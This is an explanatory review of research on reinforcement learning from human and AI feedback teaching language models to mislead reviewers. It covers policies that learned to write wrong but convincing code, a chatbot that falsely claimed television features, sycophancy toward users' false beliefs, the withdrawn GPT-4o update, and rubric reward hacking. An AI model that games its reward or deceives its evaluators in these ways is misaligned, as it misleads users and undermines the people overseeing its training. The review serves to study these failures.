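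The programming policy learned to write wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, although it had never seen those tests in training. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a ticket clerk who started with no money could give change to everyone in a queue. The untrained policy's program looked back past the start of a list, an error the evaluator noticed immediately. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious error and passed all five tests the evaluator wrote.

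Wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. For one problem, the untrained policy's program was neatly organised, and its fault was easy to locate. The trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained policy's. But it was so tangled that the evaluator relied on testing, and it passed every test they tried.

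As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on correctness and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the original rewards. On the reading task, evaluators often said they were unsure, because this reward had not improved the arguments. The control suggests that the misleading outputs came from the choice of reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

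The researchers also tried a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect wrong outputs. Such a probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. But it did little better than guessing on the policy that had learned to mislead evaluators. One possible reason is that this policy had no internal representation of which of its outputs were wrong.

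### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report problems they found in this experiment's code when they set out to build on it. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but argue that the experiment's setup was so unusual that it reveals little about how often standard training produces the behaviour.

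The most serious problems affected the reading task. During policy training, both reward models received only the question, the two choices and the policy's response. Without the story, they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of each story, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and in 86% to 88% of cases it judged that they did not.

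A policy in this position can do little except guess and then argue well for its guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. But each trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The policy that Wen and colleagues started from already answered B to 88.5% of the questions.

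They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 to handle the longer inputs. They also changed the reward model's instructions and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the training reward increased.

The programming task had milder problems. The software truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense code, which would be harder for people to read. They did not rerun this experiment.

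The replication by Chandna and colleagues covers only one of the three settings, and they did not ask people to judge the outputs. They also changed the base model, the instructions and the stories together. To separate these effects, they restored the missing and shortened stories while keeping the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance but did not fall, so the original decline must have depended partly on the older model or its instructions. They say that reward hacking disappeared here, defining it as a rising training reward with falling accuracy. But the original claim was that approval rose while correctness barely moved. Flat accuracy is consistent with that claim, and only a new human study could show whether approval would still have risen.

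Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because people with little time cannot check a long article against every answer, and the human judges in the earlier study had not seen the full stories either. They added that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they had never prompted the policies to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues answered that the earlier judges had other help, such as a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine, and that the original paper did not explain the restrictions. An appendix to that paper does omit the story from its list of the reward models' inputs. But it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out the design from the list.

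### What survives the critique

The human measurements still show that people approved more wrong answers after training. The critique is about what caused this and how often it would happen elsewhere. The dispute is easier to judge if we separate the information the reviewer lacks from the information the policy lacks.

A feedback loop becomes possible when a reviewer lacks the evidence. The evaluators had three minutes for a passage of about 3,750 words, so at 250 words a minute they could have read about a fifth of it. A reward model that is never given the story is an extreme version of this; in Lang and colleagues' terms, it receives only the log. The experiment is still relevant despite that difference.

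Withholding the story from the policy is harder to defend, because it removes most of the opportunity to earn reward honestly. Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic models started using fake Python while honest arithmetic still usually failed, and a policy that cannot find the answer has even less incentive to try honestly. Developers would also normally give a model any document they want it to answer questions about. However, Wen and colleagues report that correctness improved in a control run that rewarded it directly. If that run also used shortened stories, the policy could still learn something from them.

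The reading experiments cover only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Reward model receives the story | Reward model does not receive the story |
|---|---|---|
| Policy receives the whole story | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (Chandna and colleagues) | Not tested |
| Policy receives a fragment | Not tested | Accuracy stayed near 50% (Wen and colleagues; Chandna and colleagues with a newer model) |

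The top-right combination is the most informative. There, the policy can find the answer but the reviewer cannot check it, as will often be the case with capable models. If accuracy also rose there, the shortened stories would explain most of the original result.

The programming result looks more reliable because the reward imitated something the evaluators actually did, most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the evaluators could read the whole program. But the result depends on ten students and one small model, and nobody knows how much the length limit contributed to the tangled code.

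### When the policy has the facts and the reviewer does not

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a shopping chatbot that had a table of the products' features, which the customer could learn about only by asking. During training, a larger AI model played the customer and compared conversations as soon as they ended. As training continued, the simulated customer's satisfaction rose while the true value of its purchases fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the televisions had this resolution, when none did.

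The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots. One had trained on these immediate ratings, and the other on ratings that the simulated customer gave after learning more about how the purchase had turned out. At the end of the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether the product met their requirements, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second. For the first chatbot, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well people had done.

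In a related paper, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how often a chatbot said that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, before and after training for immediate satisfaction:

| What the chatbot's information showed | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
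| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If half of the products have the feature and the chatbot knows which ones, its claims that a product has the feature would be correct 88% of the time before training and 59% afterwards. The researchers also estimated the chatbot's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it had not become much more confused about the facts but had become less likely to report them.

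Here the policy could have answered truthfully, but training made it do so less often, perhaps because honest answers were often disappointing. In the reading task, neither choice is better news than the other, but a customer who wants an 8K television would rather hear that one is available. Access to the facts therefore does not stop training from making a model less truthful if reviewers prefer a false answer and cannot check it.

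These results also do not measure the effect in ordinary training. An AI model supplied the feedback, and the customers could not check a feature before giving their first rating. The human study compared two trained chatbots and no untrained one. No later study appears to have repeated Wen and colleagues' human evaluation with complete stories. In November 2026, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* still cited their experiment as the closest earlier result on models that learn to mislead evaluators without being deliberately trained to.

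Developers who inspect the outputs may not notice the problem, since they can fall for the same arguments as the evaluators. Reviewers may also miss problems with their own feedback. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and participants missed 91% of the swaps. In a separate test with half of the preference data corrupted, choosing the outputs that a reward model scored highest worked no better than choosing at random, yet the scores kept rising.

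## What happens when reviewers share the mistaken belief?

Reviewers who share a mistaken belief mark down the correct answer, so training on their verdicts can make it rarer. This does more harm than overlooking an error. For example, many reviewers might believe that muscle can turn into fat if a person stops exercising, which is false. A reviewer with no opinion might accept 80% of the answers on each side. Youden's J (the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones) would then be zero on this question, and the verdicts would not push the policy either way. A reviewer who believes the myth might accept 80% of the answers that repeat it but only 30% of those that correct it. J would then be −0.5, and training would favour the myth from the first step.

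As with other blind spots, an overall average can hide the questions on which reviewers share the mistaken belief. For example, a J of 0.6 on 95% of questions and −0.5 on the other 5% averages about 0.55. Showing reviewers more of the model's work would not help, because their error comes from the belief rather than from missing information.

The best-studied version of this problem is sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Some researchers also use the word for flattery and emotional validation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measure it as the share of a policy's answers that endorse the user's stance on prompts where that stance is false. A model that gets a fact wrong without any hint from the user is not being sycophantic.

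Reviewers might reward agreement because they find it kinder or more supportive, even though they know the user is wrong, or because they hold the same belief themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) links the second reason to egocentric bias, the tendency to favour whatever matches one's own views. In both cases, the reviewer chooses the answer that agrees with the user, and the reward model is trained on that choice without the reason for it.

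### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues describe the policy that ideal training would reach with the same rule as the earlier illustration with three kinds of output, but with a general reward $r$ in place of the acceptance rate. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, that policy is

$$\pi_s(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{s\,r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = E_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{s\,r}\right]$$

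As before, $s$ is the amount of optimisation (the paper writes it as β). Now let $g$ be 1 for answers that show some behaviour, such as agreeing with the user, and 0 for the rest. After training, the behaviour's frequency is $E_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{sr}]/Z$. Subtracting its starting frequency gives

$$E_{\pi_s}[g] - E_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{E_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{sr}] - E_{\text{ref}}[g]\,E_{\text{ref}}[e^{sr}]}{Z} = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g,\; e^{sr})}{Z}$$

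Since $Z$ is positive, the behaviour increases exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponentiated reward among the starting model's answers. This condition does not directly depend on whether the answers are true. A developer could in principle check the condition before training by sampling answers from the starting model and scoring them.

For a yes-or-no behaviour, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that show the behaviour, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{sr}$ over answers with and without it. When optimisation is weak, $e^{sr}$ is close to $1 + sr$, so agreement grows if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than corrections. If the reward is a pass-or-fail verdict, those means are the two acceptance rates, and the condition is that J is negative.

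Comparing mean rewards can give the wrong prediction under stronger optimisation, because the exponential weights the highest-scoring answers heavily. Suppose half of the starting model's answers agree with the user, and all of these have a reward of 1. The other half correct the user. One in ten of these corrections is excellent and has a reward of 3, while the rest have 0, so their mean reward is only 0.3. At $s = 0.5$, agreement rises from 50% to 55%, but at $s = 2$ it falls to 15%, because the model now mostly gives the excellent corrections.

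### From biased comparisons to a biased reward

When reviewers compare two agreeing answers, or two corrections, their choice reveals nothing directly about how much they value agreement, so the bias has to come from mixed pairs. If reviewers prefer the agreeing answer $y_1$ to the correction $y_0$ with probability $P$, the standard preference formula explains this by a reward difference of $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. Shapira and colleagues average this quantity over mixed pairs drawn from the starting model:

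$$B = E\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

They prove that if the formula can fit the reviewers' choices exactly, and there is enough data, $B$ equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing answers and corrections. If the fit is imperfect, $B$ has to exceed a margin that grows with the error.

$B$ can be negative even when reviewers prefer agreement in most mixed pairs. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so poor that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs, but $B$ is −0.09 because the formula gives the tenth answer a very low reward to match its 1% win rate.

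In a simpler case, a user says they think muscle turns into fat, and the model can either agree or correct them. Reviewers prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ higher than the correction. Each unit of $s$ then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, the theorem gives an increase of $0.2 \times 0.8 \times (1.5 - 1)/1.1$ at $s = 1$, or 7.3 percentage points.

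| Amount of optimisation, $s$ | Agreement, starting at 20% | Agreement, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 65% | 7% |
| 10 | 94% | 37% |

The model's own certainty delays the amplification, but prevents it entirely only if the starting model never agrees with the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues point out that $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model is sure of the facts whatever the user thinks, and say that this effectively eliminates the amplification. This holds for modest amounts of optimisation, but the last column shows that a model that agrees only 1% of the time at the start agrees 37% of the time at $s = 10$.

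### How often do rewards favour agreement?

To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's doubt or wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers meant to support the user had the higher mean reward. The rate was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

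They then sampled several answers from a different model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more samples made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. Because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, this result mainly confirms that the measured gap carries over to another model's answers. One model they tested was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

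The 30–40% figure is rough. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, and the researchers did not control for tone or length, so the encouraging tone of the agreeing answers may have raised their scores, rather than the agreement. Some prompts contain no false belief, including one in which the user guesses that the assistant's favourite colour is blue. On most prompts, the reward models scored the correction higher.

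Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at the human comparisons directly. An AI grader rated how strongly each response validated the user's claim, and whether the claim deserved it. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating response minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one, in percentage points:

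| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for validation is deserved because the user was right. The bottom row is the worrying one, and the datasets' results differ there. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users. For HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic asked paid workers to choose as if they had written the request. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

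Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person is most likely to share the belief expressed in the prompt. The contrast between the datasets fits this conjecture but supports it only weakly, because their prompts and instructions also differ. A direct test would have prompt writers and other people judge the same pairs of answers.

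### A penalty for agreement

If the reward overvalues agreement, one remedy is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from every answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive how large it should be. The penalty shrinks the weight of agreeing answers by a factor of $e^{-s\lambda}$, so agreement stays at its starting frequency when $e^{-s\lambda}m_1 = m_0$. This gives

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

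In the muscle example, $m_1/m_0$ is $1.5^s$, so $\lambda$ is 0.405, which equals the reviewers' bias, and agreement stays at 20%. The researchers prove that among all policies that agree with the false belief no more than the starting model does, this one is closest to the policy ordinary training would produce. The ranking of answers within each group does not change, so training can still make answers clearer or more detailed.

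The penalty is less useful than the proof suggests. It prevents an increase but does not reduce the original 20%. The formula also gives a different $\lambda$ for each prompt, which is impractical at scale. A single shared $\lambda$ keeps agreement steady on average but allows it to rise on some prompts and fall on others.

The bigger difficulty is that someone has to know the belief is false. Reviewers who think muscle turns into fat cannot label that belief as false. Developers can write prompts around questions with known answers, as sycophancy tests do, but for those questions they could also reward correctness directly. The penalty would be useful if it generalised from those questions to beliefs that nobody had checked, but Shapira and colleagues did not test this. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score made the selected answers less sycophantic.

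Penalising all agreement would require no labels, but it would punish the model for agreeing with users who are right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) makes the related argument that a model should remain able to change its mind for good reasons.

Even with the right labels, the software that detects agreement will miss some of it, just as reviewers miss some errors. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model can agree implicitly, through selective framing, and that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector misses a quarter of the agreeing answers in the muscle example. Those answers go unpenalized and keep their advantage of 0.405. At $s = 10$, total agreement reaches 79%, mostly in answers that the detector misses.

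### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

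OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. Its longer account describes a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes makes the effect worse.

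The mean-reward condition shows how adding a useful signal could do this. For example, if the primary reward favours corrections by 0.5 and user ratings favour agreement by 1, the combined reward favours agreement when user ratings carry more than a third of the weight. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish the weights or an experiment that removed one signal at a time. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The explanation is plausible, but no one outside the company has tested it.

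OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop a sycophantic model. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns of this kind block a release.

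User ratings and trained reviewers' verdicts are different kinds of evidence. Users judge replies to their own messages, so they already hold any belief they expressed there, and they choose which replies to rate. Trained reviewers often follow written guidelines to judge replies to other people's messages, and may not share the beliefs in them.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared user ratings with accuracy for versions of GPT-5.4-mini given different instructions. The version instructed to put accuracy above agreement scored 81.9% on a truthfulness test while a simulated user pushed back, compared with 59.6% for the default version, which had no special instructions. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy or improve an email. Those who used the accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying than others found the default,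 and trusted it less. Versions instructed to be sycophantic did not get significantly better ratings than the default, so people may have disliked being contradicted more than they enjoyed extra flattery. These tasks differed from the truthfulness test, so the ratings do not show that anyone penalised a particular correct answer.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

GPT-4o's behaviour in 2025 is a poor guide to current models, which vary widely. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model judged 240 short moral scenarios and then answered again, with or without a line of pushback from the user. The figures are how much more often a model changed its verdict with the pushback, in percentage points:

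| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 barely changed. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, so a single sycophancy score is a poor predictor of how a model will behave in a different conversation.

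Models are also sometimes right to change an answer. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the problem when challenged and dropped wrong answers far more often than correct ones. When a user stated the opposite answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing new work, and it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. Most of the models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, so these results may overstate the problem in ordinary use. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which training for reasoning strengthened resistance.

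Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question also raised inappropriate agreement, by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### Is preference training to blame?

Shapira and colleagues explain how training on preferences can amplify sycophancy, but not how much of a model's sycophancy comes from that training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three small open models. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

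Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. They asked it factual questions and, when it answered correctly, told it in various ways that it was wrong. It dropped the correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions with a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, and saw an increase from 60.5% to 63.8% at the same stage. In their harsher test, the model already dropped most of its correct answers before preference training, which may be why the increase was so small.

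Neither study is a good test of whether human reviewers cause sycophancy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other AI models, already trained on preferences, wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so human bias could have entered earlier. OLMo 3's preference data did not consist of human verdicts. For about half of it, developers labelled a large model's answers as preferred and a small model's as rejected. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained on this half alone, the sycophancy rate reached 35%, and when they swapped the labels, it fell to 0.6%.

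A search of OLMo 3's preference data found no example of a model giving in to a user's false correction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) could not locate the source of this behaviour either, and filtering out 30,000 suspect pairs reduced it only slightly. OLMo 3 apparently learned it from small differences spread across many ordinary answers, without any reviewer having approved a sycophantic one.

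## What changes when the reviewer is an AI model, or the model itself?

An AI judge repeats its mistakes across every output it scores, and it may have learned some of the same mistakes as the policy. When a policy grades itself, the reward mostly reinforces the answers the policy already tends to give. Both kinds of review can still improve a model, and self-grading has worked surprisingly well on small sets of questions.

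Developers use AI judges because human reviewers, particularly experts, are slow and expensive, and because many tasks have no answer that a program can check. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents to operate a computer by clicking and typing. Desktop software rarely reports whether an agent has done what the user asked, so a vision model judged success from the final screenshot. Training on the model's raw verdicts raised success rates by about 7.5 percentage points on average across tests on three operating systems. Adjusting the rewards for the model's measured error rates increased the gain to 12.6 points.

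A single AI judge with fixed instructions is more consistent than a group of human reviewers, so its errors tend to be systematic. The human reviewers make varied mistakes, some of which cancel out.

### How often do AI judges accept wrong answers?

Error rates vary widely between judges. Gupta and Joshi collected these measurements on mathematics, from which one can calculate Youden's J:

| Reviewer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J |
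|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acting as a judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Rule-based answer checker, on the same test | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The reward model's 2.0% comes from wrong answers that researchers had created artificially, so it may miss more natural mistakes.

If these errors were random, training with any of the three should improve a policy. But Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training with judges of 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse, while training with judges of 92% or more improved it. On a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62, which should be more than enough to improve the policy if errors were random. The judges' errors were probably systematic, or became more common on the policy's own outputs.

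A judge's error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. The fall from 68% to 17% mentioned earlier comes from this study. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so J was at most 0.17 on the stronger model's answers.

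Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. A stronger model might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its wrong solution reads like a sound one. Using a more capable judge did not reliably solve this problem. GPT-4o was little better than a seven-billion-parameter judge at judging strong models' answers. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the rates at which judges accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones levelled off at around 65% as judges became more capable, which corresponds to a J of 0.3. These models are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current judges.

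### Can a panel of judges correct one another?

Developers often try to reduce errors by having several judges vote. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges accepts 10% of wrong outputs, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of them accept a particular wrong output is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

Now suppose that 5% of wrong outputs contain a fault that none of the judges can see, and that they err independently on the rest. To keep each judge's overall rate at 10%, each must accept 5.26% of the other wrong outputs. The majority then accepts

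$$0.05 + 0.95 \times (3 \times 0.0526^2 \times 0.9474 + 0.0526^3) = 0.058$$

| Wrong outputs accepted by | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of three | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| A majority of nine | 0.09% | 5.0% |

The panel would accept at least 5% of wrong outputs no matter how many judges it had, and unanimous agreement is far weaker evidence than it appears. With three judges, the shared fault accounts for 87% of the wrong outputs that the panel accepts, so training would reinforce it more than any other mistake. If every wrong output eventually had this fault, the panel would accept them all.

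Real judges share a lot of errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

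$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation. A developer could add any number of judges with this correlation, and the panel would still have at most $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, barely above its best member's 71.8%.

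People also disagree about many of these items, so disagreeing with the majority is not always a mistake. But Kohli got a similar figure, 1.99 effective votes, on a test of choosing the better of two responses, where the right choices were fixed in advance.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better response 91–93% of the time. Three independent judges with 92% accuracy would reach about 98% by majority vote, but the majority vote of these three models reached only 93.3%. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

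Using judges from different companies therefore may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different providers as between Google's Gemini models. Kohli found only slightly more correlation within model families than across them. Frontier judges' errors were much less correlated with those of small open-weight models (0.07). Adding five of these weaker judges to six frontier ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was less accurate than the three frontier judges on the general test (91.5% against 93.3%) but more accurate on a safety test (71.3% against 68.0%), where the frontier judges were much weaker.

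The studies measured judges on fixed outputs and did not use them to train a policy. They also measured correlations among judges, not between a judge and a policy. But strong models from different companies seem to share mistakes, so a policy from one company and a judge from another may well share some too.

### Training with weak and strong rubric judges

For open-ended tasks, developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the particular question. In the experiments by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the judge marked each criterion as met ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$), and the policy's reward was the weighted share that it met:

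$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Before training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it. These are the shares of new credits that were wrong:

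| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward climbed while the panel's score levelled off. The share of wrong medical credits rose by about the same amount for policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger policy did not avoid the problem.

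Part of the rise may come from how Mahmoud and colleagues measured it. The share covers only new credits, so it goes up when genuine improvements run out, even if the judge is no easier to fool. A separate medical test gives better evidence of harm. With the weak judge, the policy's score on that test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score kept rising. Each setting had only one training run, and the panel consists of AI models that may share the judges' errors.

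The judges' most common error was giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, for example by naming a drug but not its dose when the criterion required both. They also credited claims that the answer only implied, and answers that were on the right topic but missed the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. Training barely changed these proportions, so the policy apparently produced more of the same errors rather than new kinds.

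A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric has the wrong criteria. A more accurate judge will not fix this. On medical questions, frontier judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include, and under 9% went to checking that its claims were true or that it left out undesirable content.

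*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the loss in quality to adding up scores for individual criteria, which lets many minor points make up for missing a critical one. In one medical answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. Rewarding a group of criteria only when the answer met every criterion in it recovered a third of the lost quality, with no change to the criteria's wording. Shortening the answers recovered almost none.

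A biased judge can make a policy worse even if the rubric is good. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, training raised a policy's score on a medical test from 42.8 to 47.4 with an ordinary judge. When the researchers added a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

### When the policy stops answering the question

Some policies learn a short output that the judge accepts for almost any question, and then produce little else. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of outputs ended up the same and contained no solution. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed in a similar way within about 170 steps. Researchers have since trained judges to reject such outputs, with some success.

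A person reading a few samples would notice this sort of collapse at once, but it's harder to notice when the outputs also look good to other judges. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited judges that gave verdicts without reasoning first, whatever the judges' size. Policies trained with reasoning judges learned to produce outputs that also fooled the stronger model the researchers used as their standard of quality. Those outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on a public creative-writing test. A developer who checked the policy with that stronger model would have concluded that training had gone well.

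### How a policy can learn from its own votes

A policy can also supply its own reward. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on test questions without using the answers. For each question, the policy wrote 64 solutions, and a program took the most common final answer as the label. Solutions that matched the label got a reward of 1 and the rest got 0. Training made the matching solutions more probable, and the next time the question came up, the label was set by the updated policy's solutions.

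Most of the rewards can be correct even when the policy is usually wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. When a label was wrong, the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most did not match it, so they correctly received a reward of 0.

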